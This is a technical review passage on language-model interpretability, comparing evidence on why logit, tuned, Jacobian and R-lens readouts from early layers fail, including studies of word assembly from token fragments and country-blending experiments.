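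Direct measurements of concepts avoid this problem. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) tracked 17 types of concept in 29 model architectures and compared each concept's direction at the start and end of the layers where the model assembles it. The average cosine similarity was 0.285 (an angle of about 73 degrees), so a direction learned at one layer can be nearly useless a few layers later. Some of the change may come from new content, since the model is assembling the concept in these layers.

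Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, separated the two more carefully in 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small. Concept directions turned together by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. A single rotation, estimated from ordinary text without reference to the concepts, explained 93 percent of the variance in their positions at the next layer, compared with 76 percent when they were assumed not to have moved. Two models trained from different random seeds stored their concepts in nearly perpendicular sets of directions.

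Oskin also suggests why a model would keep its working concepts away from the output directions, which are the ones the unembedding reads. Attention averages information from many tokens. If that information were in the output directions, averaging would mix each word's prediction with its neighbors'. To test this, Oskin rotated the vectors 10 degrees toward the output directions before attention averaged them. This damaged predictions 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. The difference almost vanished when each position kept its own rotated vector, without averaging.

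Yet the same models produced most of the answer by adding new content in the last few MLPs, not by rotating concepts into the output directions. Between layers 8 and 11, where the answer usually becomes readable, the best-fitting rotation explained only 38 percent of the change. The vectors also grew 1.74 times longer, which no rotation can do. The early layers of these models seem to hold the information needed for an answer in other coordinates, and the late layers seem to compute the answer from it. As Oskin notes, decoding the stream cannot distinguish a rotated answer from an added one, because the resulting vector is the same.

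### What the view predicts

If coordinates are the only problem, a suitable linear map should make early layers readable for each input, so the same map should turn the Paris state into "Paris" and the Rome state into "Rome". A lower average divergence is not enough to show this, because a lens can achieve it by giving common words sensible probabilities on every text, as an early translator that consisted mostly of its bias would.

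The prediction holds in some cases. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin tested whether one component in the middle of a model passes information to a later one. The correlation between the first component's output and the second's input was −0.02, which would suggest no connection, when the output was expressed through the unembedding and the input in its own layer's coordinates. It was 0.28 when both were in the second component's coordinates. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that a tuned lens raised the score for geography prompts at layer 22 of a Gemma model from 0.26 to 0.70. Across models, the tuned lens made information readable at earlier layers, but a gap remained between what linear and nonlinear methods could detect.

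In other cases a linear map helps little. *LatentLens* (2026) found that, on image patches, the tuned lens beat the logit lens by 1.8 percentage points in one of four vision-language models and did worse in the other three. This may be because the tuned lens learns from next-token predictions, which have no obvious meaning in the middle of an image. In a small Mamba model, Paulo and colleagues found that the tuned lens still decoded the earliest layers to the input token. They attribute this to the model using the same matrix to look up and score tokens.

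In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens gave no meaningful readouts in the first third of the model, even though its translators could rotate, stretch and shift the vectors. The early layers may encode the concepts in a way that no linear map can read, or they may not contain the concepts yet.

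## The view that early layers have not yet formed the content

Changing an early layer's coordinates cannot recover a concept that the model has not computed yet. On this view, a lens produces an output like "valea" when the layer contains no concept to read, because the first layers are still identifying the words and names in the text.

### Four stages of inference

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes that language models work in four stages. In the first, detokenization, the model combines neighboring tokens into representations of whole words and names. In the second, feature engineering, it builds up features of these words and names, such as facts about them. The third stage starts about halfway through the layers, where the model turns the features into candidates for the next token. In the fourth, the last layers narrow the candidates down.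 If this is right, a method for detecting predictions should find few in the first half of the model.

The hypothesis grew out of an experiment on GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Lad and colleagues deleted single layers, or swapped two neighboring layers, and compared the output with that of the intact model. The models typically kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy, and changes to the middle layers did little harm. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined the models' predictions, spreading probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on one wrong answer.

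This sensitivity is weak evidence that the first layer assembles words. The later layers all learned to work with vectors the first layer had processed, so removing it gives them unfamiliar input whatever its function. Swapping the last two layers of a Pythia model did similar damage, though those layers do not assemble words. In Pythia, the first MLP runs in parallel with attention, so it receives only the current token and cannot combine word fragments. Lad and colleagues therefore treat the first layer as an extension of the initial token lookup and place word assembly immediately after it.

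Attention gives more direct evidence. Early layers direct a larger share of their attention to the previous five tokens than later layers do, as one would expect if the model were joining neighboring fragments. Attention consists of several parallel heads, each with its own rule for choosing which earlier tokens to draw on. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier fragments of a four-token word to its last fragment.

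The evidence that the second stage contains few predictions is flawed because it comes from the logit lens. The KL divergence between the lens's output and the final prediction hardly falls until about halfway through the model. But a coordinate mismatch would produce the same curve, and Lombardo and colleagues used tuned lenses to find many predictions in early layers where the logit lens showed almost none.

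### Assembling a name from fragments

Suppose a tokenizer splits "Verona" into "Ver" and "ona". Before the first layer, the vector at "ona" identifies only that fragment, which could also be the end of "Barcelona" or "Arizona". Attention only brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector at "Ver" will never contain the whole name, and the name has to form at "ona".

The model combines the tokens "Ver" and "ona" into a representation of "Verona" in two steps. Attention heads first carry a signal from "Ver" to "ona". The MLP then combines this signal with the representation of "ona", and the result resembles the vector that "Verona" would have if it were a single token. Later layers can look up facts about Verona, such as its country, only after both steps.

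*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes how a model processes the name "Michael Jordan". At the second word, the model adds "previous token is Michael" to "current token is Jordan", and MLPs use the combination to retrieve what the model knows about him, including basketball and Chicago. A readout at "Jordan" should not show "basketball" before the model combines the two words, except as a guess about people called Jordan in general.

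### Recovering whole words from one vector

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the vector at a word's last token represents the whole word. They took words that Llama 2 7B splits into several tokens and saved the last token's vector at each layer. They then inserted that vector at the input of a new run, in place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model produced the complete word 64 percent of the time, although it had never received such vectors as input in training.

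About 77 percent of the words could be recovered from at least one layer, and the remaining 23 percent from none. These failures are ambiguous in the same way as a noisy lens readout. The model may never have assembled those words, or it may have assembled them in a form it cannot interpret when given the vector as input.

A second test compared real words with nonwords made by shuffling fragments. A classifier given only the last fragment's vector did little better than chance in the first few layers but reached 89 percent accuracy at layer 13. When given the second-to-last fragment's vector instead, it was only 61 percent accurate. The model therefore seems to respond to the completed word, not just to fragments that often occur together.

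Later processing depends on this assembly. Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries in two and asked the model for their capitals, which it got right 88 percent of the time. They then removed the MLP outputs that matched the country's full name, which were in about 5 percent of the layers. Accuracy fell to 41 percent, compared with 74 percent when they removed the same number of MLP outputs at random. This is good support for the view that content forms late, because a model that cannot put the name together often cannot reach the fact a reader would look for.

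### Which fragments the heads connect

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the first step without running a model at all. They examined the weights of the first attention layer in GPT-2 small. The vector that enters this layer is the sum of a token vector $e$ and a position vector $p$. To decide how much position $i$ should draw on an earlier position $j$, each head multiplies the two vectors through a learned matrix $W$. Ignoring normalization and the head's constant terms, the score is

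$$(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^\top = e_iWe_j^\top + p_iWp_j^\top + e_iWp_j^\top + p_iWe_j^\top$$

The first term on the right depends only on the two tokens. In head 7, "sap" scores highest of all 50,257 tokens for the fragment "iens", as in "sapiens". For "Jackson", the highest is "Peter".

To check that these were not isolated cases, Kamoda and colleagues tested whether high scores identify pairs of tokens that often occur together in real text. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair that often occurs together scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that does not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 averaged 0.88, the highest of the layer's 12 heads. The position-dependent terms favor nearby tokens, so the head attends most to tokens that are both close and related.

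The analysis explains where the heads attend, but not whether a word results. A word that is already a single token needs no assembly, so something should stop the heads from joining it to its neighbor. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found what does this.

### Attention carries the signal and the MLP combines it

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching to separate the two steps. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as one token and fed them to the model in two pieces. They measured success by canonicity, the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece and the intact word's vector near the end of the model. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", scores 0.91, but "error", split into "err" and "or", scores 0.48.

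Low scores coincide with actual misreadings by the model. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the intact word. But when the split is "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

"Poor" and "error" share their last fragment, so any difference at that position must come from the first fragment. Busigin and Pinter copied the output of attention at the last fragment from the successful word into the failed one. Doing this in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53 percent of the gap between the two runs on average. The effect is mostly specific to assembling words. On a comparable measure, the same intervention closed 51 percent of the gap for split words but only 6 percent for ordinary phrases such as "the cat"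 and "a cat".

Other pairs, such as "folder" and "food", share the first fragment, "fo". Copying the attention output between these words closed only 1 percent of the gap, because attention carried nearly the same signal in both. Copying the MLP's output closed 53 percent. Attention therefore carries information about the earlier fragment to the last position, and the MLP largely determines whether the two fragments make a word.

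The signal from attention is faint. Most of it comes from three heads, whose outputs have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the intact word's initial vector, so a lens would be unlikely to decode the word from that signal alone.

Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLP as then retrieving the word from an internal lexicon, but Busigin and Pinter found evidence against this. When they scaled the MLP's output up from zero, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, without the jump they would expect if the MLP were looking up a discrete entry.

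### How many layers assembly takes

Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiments on twelve models from eight families and found the same two steps in all of them, concentrated in the first 6 to 30 percent of the layers. To measure the depth, they copied the last fragment's entire vector from a successful run into a failed one and recorded the first layer where this closed at least 80 percent of the gap. The table covers eight of the models, with layers numbered from zero.

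| Model | Parameters | Positional encoding | Number of layers | Layer reached, two fragments | Layer reached, four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 6.0 billion | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.0 billion | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | Rotary | 24 | 3 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 6 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 7.1 billion | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 17 |
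| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 1.3 billion | Learned | 24 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | Learned | 48 | 7 | 17 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.7 billion | Learned | 32 | 10 | 14 |

The depth depends on positional encoding, the way a model represents word order, and not on scale. Rotary encoding makes the distance between two tokens directly available to attention. Learned encoding adds a separate vector for each absolute position, so a head has to compute from two such vectors that one token comes just before another. Busigin and Pinter suggest that this is why models with learned encoding need more layers, but have not tested this. GPT-J-6B, which uses rotary encoding, needs a single layer after the first, while OPT-6.7B, which uses learned encoding, needs ten, though the two are similar in size and use the same tokenizer. The two Pythia models need the same number of layers as each other despite a 17-fold difference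 in size.

Longer words take more layers, but the number of layers does not grow in proportion to length. In Llama 2 7B, a word split into six fragments reaches the threshold at layer 6. Each middle fragment relays the signal from the first one, about a layer later than the fragment before it.

An early layer also indicates whether assembly will succeed. Busigin and Pinter averaged the last fragment's vectors over successful words and over failed ones, and took the direction from one average to the other:

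$$\hat{d} = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\|\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}\|}$$

At layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, the projection of a new word's vector onto this direction predicts the outcome with an AUROC of 0.94 for words on their own. A direction fitted to words in natural text reaches 0.97. Both figures exclude the middle 60 percent of words by canonicity, so borderline cases would be harder to predict. Still, layer 2 clearly holds readable information, even if it concerns the state of the word rather than an abstract concept.

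All these words have a single-token form, because the method needs one for comparison. Rare names and technical terms don't have one, and Busigin and Pinter leave open whether the model assembles them in the same way. Some of the words that Kaplan and colleagues recovered are naturally split, but their experiment does not separate the roles of attention and the MLP as precisely.

### A mixture of two countries

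A different experiment suggests that an important change happens well after words are complete. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report that several measures of the Jacobian lens's output change together at about layer 38 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, on their scale of 0 to 100. For example, the scores concentrate on a few tokens, and the top word begins to persist from one position to the next. But these measures all depend on the lens, so they would look the same whether the early layers contained nothing to read or the lens could not read what was there.

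To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model ambiguous input and tracked its internal state without using a lens. They replaced the initial vector of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors,

$$(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, and varied $\alpha$ from 0, which is purely country B, to 1, which is purely country A. At each layer, they measured how far the mixed state had moved along the line from the pure B state to the pure A state:

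$$s_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{\langle h_\ell(\alpha)-h_\ell(0),\ h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\rangle}{\|h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\|^2}$$

In the early layers, this share is roughly proportional to the mixture, so an input that is 70 percent Japan and 30 percent France would give a state about 70 percent of the way to Japan. From about layer 38, the state is close to one country or the other and switches abruptly when $\alpha$ crosses a threshold. The switch stays about equally sharp in all later layers. Even for the most ambiguous mixtures, individual prompts in the middle and late layers tend to fall on one side or the other.

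This is the best evidence that the change at layer 38 occurs in the model itself and is not an artifact of the Jacobian lens. It fits the view that representations in early layers stay close to the input and that an interpretation forms only later.

However, the experiment does not show that the early layers lack a concept of France when the input is simply "France". The calculation sets the pure states to 0 and 1 at every layer, so it cannot detect when either state changes from representing a token to representing a concept. When Gurnee and colleagues did apply the Jacobian lens, unmixed countries began to appear in its readouts after only a few layers. The most ambiguous mixtures did not produce a country in the readouts until layer 38. A model may need many layers to resolve a blend that never occurs in ordinary text, and far fewer to recognize a familiar name.

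### Assembly ends before readouts improve

Unfinished words don't seem to fully explain why early readouts are illegible, because a readout can fail for several layers after a word is mostly complete. In Llama 2 7B, the last fragment of a two-piece word holds most of what the model needs by layer 2. Kaplan and colleagues tried to read such words in the same model by finding the whole word whose initial vector best matched the last fragment's vector. This began to work well only at layer 8 and succeeded for more than 80 percent of words at layer 15.

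Some of this delay may reflect work the model still has to do. A patch at layer 2 shows that later layers can complete the word from what is there, but the word may not be finished at that point. Kaplan and colleagues found that MLPs begin to write recognizable whole words around layers 3 and 4. But Busigin and Pinter found that removing any single MLP after layer 3 barely changed the final representation. The word seems to be largely determined several layers before the readout can reliably identify it.

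Unfinished words are unlikely to explain why the logit lens fails for so much longer in GPT-Neo than in GPT-2 XL, because the two model families assemble words at similar depths. GPT-2 XL takes 7 of its 48 layers (15 percent) to assemble a word split into two pieces, and GPT-Neo-1.3B takes 5 of 24 (21 percent). Yet the lens gives readable guesses early in GPT-2 XL and none in the first two-thirds of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The two GPT-Neo models differ in size, but size had little effect on the depth of assembly in the twelve models.

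This view also has trouble explaining poor readouts for words that need no assembly. The countries in the mixture experiment were all single tokens, but the Jacobian lens did not rank them highly in the very first layers, even when they were unmixed. In the Mars prompt, the logit lens still gives fragments at "is" past the halfway point of Sonnet 4.5, although "is" is a common word that tokenizers do not normally split.

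A defender of the view can answer that forming whole words is only the first step, and that working out "Mars" from several of them happens in the second of the four stages. This is a reasonable explanation for "Mars" in the first third of Sonnet 4.5, but not for "France", which the input names outright, or for layers 38 to 58, where the Jacobian lens begins to find intermediate concepts.

### What the view predicts

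If the early layers have not formed a concept, no better method should find it there, be it a new lens, a nonlinear probe or a patch. The coordinate view predicts instead that the right linear map will make the concept readable. A single convincing success can therefore refute the claim that a concept is absent, but a failure rules out only the method that failed.

The prediction is also stricter for some concepts than for others. A familiar association with a single word could form as soon as the model has recognized that word, but an inference from several words can form only after attention has combined them. The post *R-Lens* reports that its modified Jacobian lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, which counts against the claim that early layers hold no abstract content at all. Finding "Mars" at "is" equally early would be a much more serious problem for the view, because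 the model would have had only two or three layers to combine the words that identify the planet.

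## The view that the reading method breaks down at a distance

A lens may fail to show a concept that an early layer holds and the rest of the model uses. Every lens replaces the layers that follow with something simple, and the earlier the layer, the more of the model this substitute has to approximate. If the error grows with each layer replaced, early readouts will be the worst even when the early layers hold the concept.

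The right matrix would correct a coordinate mismatch, but there may be no matrix that corrects this problem, because the later layers are nonlinear and can process the same direction differently in different texts. The Jacobian lens is the best place to look for the problem, since its matrix is derived from the later layers rather than fitted to make good predictions.

### From a small change to a list of words

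Take one prompt, and let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the residual vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Add a small vector $\delta$ to it and run the remaining layers. Attention spreads the change to later positions, so the final vector at every position $t' \geq t$ shifts a little. If $\delta$ is small enough, the shift is proportional to it:

$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

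The matrix on the right is the Jacobian. Each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of the final vector changes as one coordinate of the early vector changes.

A single prompt's Jacobian mixes the model's general readiness to say a word with the particular use it makes of the concept in that text. To isolate the general part, Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced the lens in July 2026, average over starting positions, over all later positions and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each:

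$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\geq t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an early vector by $J_\ell$ estimates what it contributes to the final vectors, and the model's usual last steps turn the result into words:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Later positions matter because models often retrieve a fact before they use it. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, a model may retrieve "basketball" at "Jordan", a few tokens before it has to predict that word.

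The method involves no training. Software computes the derivatives by working backward from the final layer and averages them. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues start from the second-to-last layer instead, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier.

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so its own Jacobian is $I + F'$, where $F'$ is the Jacobian of what it adds. Ignoring other positions, the Jacobian of all the later layers is the product

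$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = (I + F'_L)\cdots(I + F'_{\ell+1})$$

If the later layers' outputs did not depend on $h_\ell$, every $F'$ would be zero and only $I$ would remain. Multiplying out the brackets for two layers gives four terms, and each further layer doubles the number. Forty layers give about a trillion terms, and the logit lens keeps only one of them.

Suppose that in the two-token model whose early layer stored its cities a quarter turn away, the later layers made that quarter turn on every text. Each prompt's Jacobian would then be the rotation that the tuned lens had to learn, and so would the average. But real layers are not linear, which is a problem for the formula because it multiplies the whole vector by a Jacobian, and a Jacobian describes the effect of small changes.

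### The blank first third of Sonnet 4.5

Up to about layer 38 of Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens shows almost nothing. The model's next token hardly ever appears among the lens's top words, though this means little by itself because the lens isn't meant to predict the next token. The scores also have no standouts. Gurnee and colleagues measured their excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high when a few values lie far above the rest. It is near zero through the first third of the model, as if the scores for the whole vocabulary were random.

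The lens has one direction per token, given by a row of $W_U J_\ell$. In the early layers, a small share of the stream's dimensions accounts for most of the variation among these directions. At about layer 38, the directions spread across most of the stream's dimensions.

This last measure is the most informative because it does not depend on the content of any particular text. The averaged matrix has collapsed, so the lens would give similar scores to very different early vectors, and its readouts from early layers would be poor whatever those layers contained. The collapse may have occurred because averaging removed real effects, or because the later layers do not respond to most early directions in any way that leads to particular words.

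Gurnee and colleagues write that they do not know whether the empty range is "a fact about the model or an artifact of the lens". The early layers may do low-level parsing, with concepts forming only in later layers. Or the early layers may already hold content that the model could put into words, but in a form that the averaged Jacobian misses because it has to span so many layers. The experiment with blended countries suggests a real change near layer 38 but does not decide between the two explanations.

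Too small a sample is unlikely to explain the degraded readouts. With only ten prompts, the lens found intermediate concepts better than the older lenses did, and increasing the number to a thousand helped only modestly. But that test counted a concept as found if it appeared at any layer, so it provides little evidence about the early layers in particular.

### What an average preserves

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, by Yan, Ding and colleagues at Alibaba, works out when an averaged Jacobian is a good readout. Let $f(h)$ be the average of the final vectors at the current and later positions, given an early vector $h$. The matrix that best predicts $f(h)$ from $h$, allowing for a constant, is the least-squares slope $\text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$. By a result of the statistician Charles Stein, the averaged Jacobian equals this slope if $h$ has a Gaussian distribution:

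$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Under that condition, the Jacobian lens uses the best possible linear map from the layer to the model's future outputs.

Even the best linear map can miss all the information a layer carries about the output. Suppose $h$ is a single number with a Gaussian distribution around zero, and the later layers compute $h^2$. The slope is $2h$, which averages to zero, and the best-fitting line is flat. A lens would show nothing, although $h$ completely determines the output. A separate error arises when the distribution is not Gaussian, because the average slope then differs from the slope of the best-fitting line. Yan and colleagues estimated both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that both shrink, along with the measured total error, as the layer approaches the output, which is consistent with the distance view.

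Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that transformer states are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few very large coordinates. Yan and colleagues include a term for this, but if it is large, "best linear readout" no longer describes the lens well. The formula also treats the final vectors as depending only on $h$, although they also depend on the rest of the text.

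The formula is also in tension with the usual argument for Jacobians. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* prefers them to regression because regression also picks up concepts that only tend to accompany the one in the layer. If the formula held exactly, the two methods would give the same matrix, so neither could be better at excluding those concepts.

Ostrow and colleagues offer an account that does not need the Gaussian assumption. An average of matrices need not resemble any of the matrices that went into it, and they show this for four open models read at the halfway point. What survives the averaging depends on three quantities. For a direction $v$ of length 1 in the early layer,

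$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect that a change along $v$ has on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. The factor $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect stays about the same from one later token to the next, as a document's topic would, and $\rho_c$ is high if the effect is the same in different texts.

Suppose a later layer passes a feature on unchanged in half of all texts and reverses its sign in the other half. The feature still has its full effect in each text, but $\rho_c$ is zero and the lens shows nothing. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt stating that today is opposite day, after which the model has to process everything differently.

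They checked the theory on a small transformer trained to predict sequences with known hidden features. They varied how long a feature persisted or how fast it rotated from token to token, and could predict how strongly the lens would respond to it.

Distance matters on this account because each extra layer is another chance for texts to diverge. If, for illustration, every layer preserved 95 percent of a direction's consistency, 77 percent would remain after five layers and 13 percent after forty. Consistent with this account, Yan and colleagues found that the individual Jacobians in Qwen3-8B are larger for early layers than for late ones. Early vectors therefore influence the output strongly, so weak influence cannot explain the blank readouts.

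The lens's results also depend on how researchers average the Jacobians. When Yan and colleagues kept only the 20% of position pairs with the largest Jacobians, the number of places where the lens found an intermediate concept rose from 18.7 to 22.1 per prompt. Keeping only the top 1% reduced it to 16.5. In a small model, a noisy average may be worse than no correction, which would fit the finding in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* that the plain logit lens performed best at every layer of GPT-2 small.

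### Moving the target

If distance causes the blank readouts, a lens aimed at a nearer layer should recover what a lens aimed at the last layer misses. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested this on two models that run the same layers repeatedly. Ouro-2.6B passes its vectors through 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 has two opening layers, a four-layer core that can run any number of times (sixteen here), and two closing layers. Wang and Reid treated each pass through a layer as a separate layer and fitted lenses to several targets along the way.

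When Huginn is given the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", the lens aimed at the end of the model ranks "Tokyo" first at rounds 14 and 15. The lens aimed at the end of round 4 ranks it first at rounds 2 and 3, and lenses aimed at rounds 8 and 12 detect it just before their own targets. All four lenses decode the same run, so the answer was present almost from the start, but each lens could detect it only within about two rounds of its target. A researcher who used only the lens aimed at the end of the model would wrongly conclude that the answer forms late.

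Uneven targets can even create an apparent trend. With four lenses, the number of readable concepts in Huginn seemed to grow with depth. When Wang and Reid added a target at the end of every round, the count leveled off after the first few rounds and jumped only in the final layers.

Results from Ouro give a similar reason for caution. The lens aimed at the last layer decodes the first three passes as punctuation. But on a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", lenses aimed at the end of each pass decode "boots" and "shoe" in the first pass and "Italy" in the second.

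The number of layers only partly explains the failure. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model that Wang and Reid used for comparison, "Italy" remained readable across a span of 39 layers, even though the averaged matrix reproduced the final state poorly overall. In Ouro, the concept was lost between the second pass and the third, over spans of 32 to 60 layers, although the matrix reproduced the overall state better than it did in Qwen. Ouro's developers trained it so that the unembedding can decode the end of every pass. Wang and Reid conclude that each pass turns its results into something close to words, and the next pass re-encodes them in a way that no averaged matrix can capture. A lens can therefore fail over a moderate distance if the layers in between transform a concept differently in different texts.

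Another reason for Huginn's short range is that the model feeds its encoding of the input back in at every round and recomputes its intermediate results from that encoding. When Wang and Reid stopped feeding it back in after the eighth round, the answer disappeared from the readout within one round. Ordinary models have no such mechanism, so their useful range may be much longer.

An ordinary model also has no convenient target nearer than the final layer. A matrix from layer 5 to layer 24 produces a vector in layer 24's coordinates, which the unembedding decodes badly, so a second matrix has to map that vector to the final layer. Wang and Reid compared such two-step matrices with the direct ones in Qwen3.6-27B and found cosine similarities between 0.69 and 0.95, with the lowest for the layers farthest from the split. A two-step lens would therefore resemble the direct lens in many respects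 and might share its failures.

Wang and Reid attribute only some of the blank readouts to distance. Readouts from the early layers of each pass through Ouro are nearly empty even when the target is the end of that same pass, and Wang and Reid judge that the content is absent there. Their comparison between passes is sound because the distances to the targets are equal, and the first pass gives "boots" while the second gives "Italy". Within a pass, though, the early layers are farther from the target than the middle layers, so distance could explain part of the difference between their readouts.

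They also identify a limitation that remains whichever target is chosen. A Jacobian measures influence on the output, so the lens gives a very low score to a concept that the model holds but is not yet using, and cannot distinguish it from a concept the model lacks.

### Correcting the backward pass

The R-lens keeps the Jacobian lens's average and target but changes how the derivatives pass back through each layer. To reduce the errors that build up along the way, it uses three rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among its inputs so that the shares add up to that output. The rules deal with the weakness noted above, that the Jacobian lens applies a description of small changes to an entire vector.

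The first rule concerns normalization, which divides a vector by its size. Doubling the vector doesn't change the result, so the ordinary derivative along the vector's direction is zero. The R-lens treats the divisor as a constant, which turns normalization into rescaling.

Another rule applies to the MLP's activation function, which in many models multiplies its input $z$ by the sigmoid of $z$, a number between 0 and 1. For $z = -2$, the sigmoid is 0.12 and the output is $-0.24$. The ordinary slope there is $-0.09$, and multiplying it by $-2$ gives $+0.18$, which has the wrong sign. The R-lens holds the sigmoid fixed at 0.12, so multiplying by $-2$ recovers the output of $-0.24$ exactly.

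The remaining rule covers the step where the MLP multiplies two branches. If the branches are 3 and 4, the output is 12, but ordinary derivatives credit each branch with the full 12, for a total of 24. The R-lens credits each branch with half the output, 6, so the total is 12.

The rules change only the backward pass, so the model's output stays the same, and attention keeps its ordinary derivatives. The rules make each of these steps accurate for the text used to compute it, but the lens still averages over a thousand other texts. They may still reduce the cancellation, because the sigmoid is always positive, while the ordinary slope of the curved function can be positive or negative depending on the input.

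The developers tested the R-lens on five kinds of prompt, each with a concept that a good readout should show.

| Category | Example | Concept to find |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step fact | The color of the fourth planet from the Sun | Mars |
| Other language | A Spanish question about the opposite of "grande" | small |
| Association | Strangers whisper and hold up their phones at someone buying groceries | fame |
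| Spelling error | "resturant" | restaurant |
| Poetry | The first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | dog |

A lens's score at each layer was how often the concept appeared among its top ten words. The R-lens scored higher than the Jacobian lens in every model except the smallest ordinary model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters. The R-lens's advantage grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. The advantage held both over all layers and over the first half alone. This pattern fits the distance view if larger models have more layers over which errors can build up, but the models also differ in family and training.

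The two lenses differ widely in some individual examples. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" by layer 2, while the Jacobian lens first shows it at layer 14. At "Jordan" in the Michael Jordan prompt, "basketball" appears at layer 4 with the R-lens and at layer 20 with the Jacobian lens. At "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens ranks it below 1,000.

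To estimate how early such a reading could be possible, the developers trained linear probes to tell apart ten members of a category, such as ten famous athletes, and noted the first layer where a probe was at least 99 percent accurate. The R-lens came much closer to these layers than the Jacobian lens did. The developers acknowledge that these layers are only a rough limit, since the R-lens found the concept before the probe did for landmarks. In other cases the limit may be too early, because a probe can tell apart ten athletes by their surnames alone if the surnames differ, before the model has retrieved anything about their sports.

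The improvement does not extend to every use of the lens. *U-Space* (2026), which uses Jacobian-lens directions to detect when a language model is uncertain, compared the two lenses layer by layer on that task. Their results were strongly correlated, and the R-lens gave no improvement in the early layers.

### Whether "Japan" is already in "sushi"

The R-lens developers conclude that early layers clearly contain content the model could put into words, since otherwise their lens would have nothing to show. The strength of this argument depends on where a word like "Japan" comes from.

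The vector for "sushi" may point partly toward "Japan" even before the first layer, because words that often occur together tend to get related starting vectors. The review of the Anthropic paper considers a similar possibility for prompts about champagne, in which a general direction for "Frenchness" would link the drink, the country and Paris. The reviewer thinks this unlikely, because swapping the country had more effect than swapping the answer. But that test used middle layers, so it does not show what a vector contains at layer 2.

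The word "Japan" could also come from the matrix. Both lenses use a matrix computed from the later layers, where the model connects sushi with Japan. The reviewer argues that a Jacobian avoids this problem because a tiny change is too small to trigger further retrieval, so the lens shows only what is already in the vector. But this argument applies only to the parts of retrieval that need a nonlinear step. The matrix would still include any part that works as a fixed linear map, and that part may be large, since Oskin found that such a map accounts for about three quarters of what a layer adds in a small model. "Japan" at layer 2 may then mean that the later layers usually turn a "sushi" vector into something about Japan.

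The other examples vary in how well they answer this objection. "Basketball" at "Jordan" looks like the result of combining two names, but Michael Jordan is so famous that the surname alone might suggest the sport. Running the lens on "the river Jordan" would settle this. If "basketball" still appeared at layer 4, the first name would have played no part. The best counterexample is the misspelling "aganst", where the R-lens ranks "against" first at layer 4 and the Jacobian lens never shows it. If the tokenizer splits the misspelling into fragments, as it probably does, the last fragment alone would hardly suggest "against". The model must have combined the fragments, at about the depth where Llama 2 7B assembles split words. The R-lens is therefore reading real content at an early layer, though that content is the identity of a word and not an inference.

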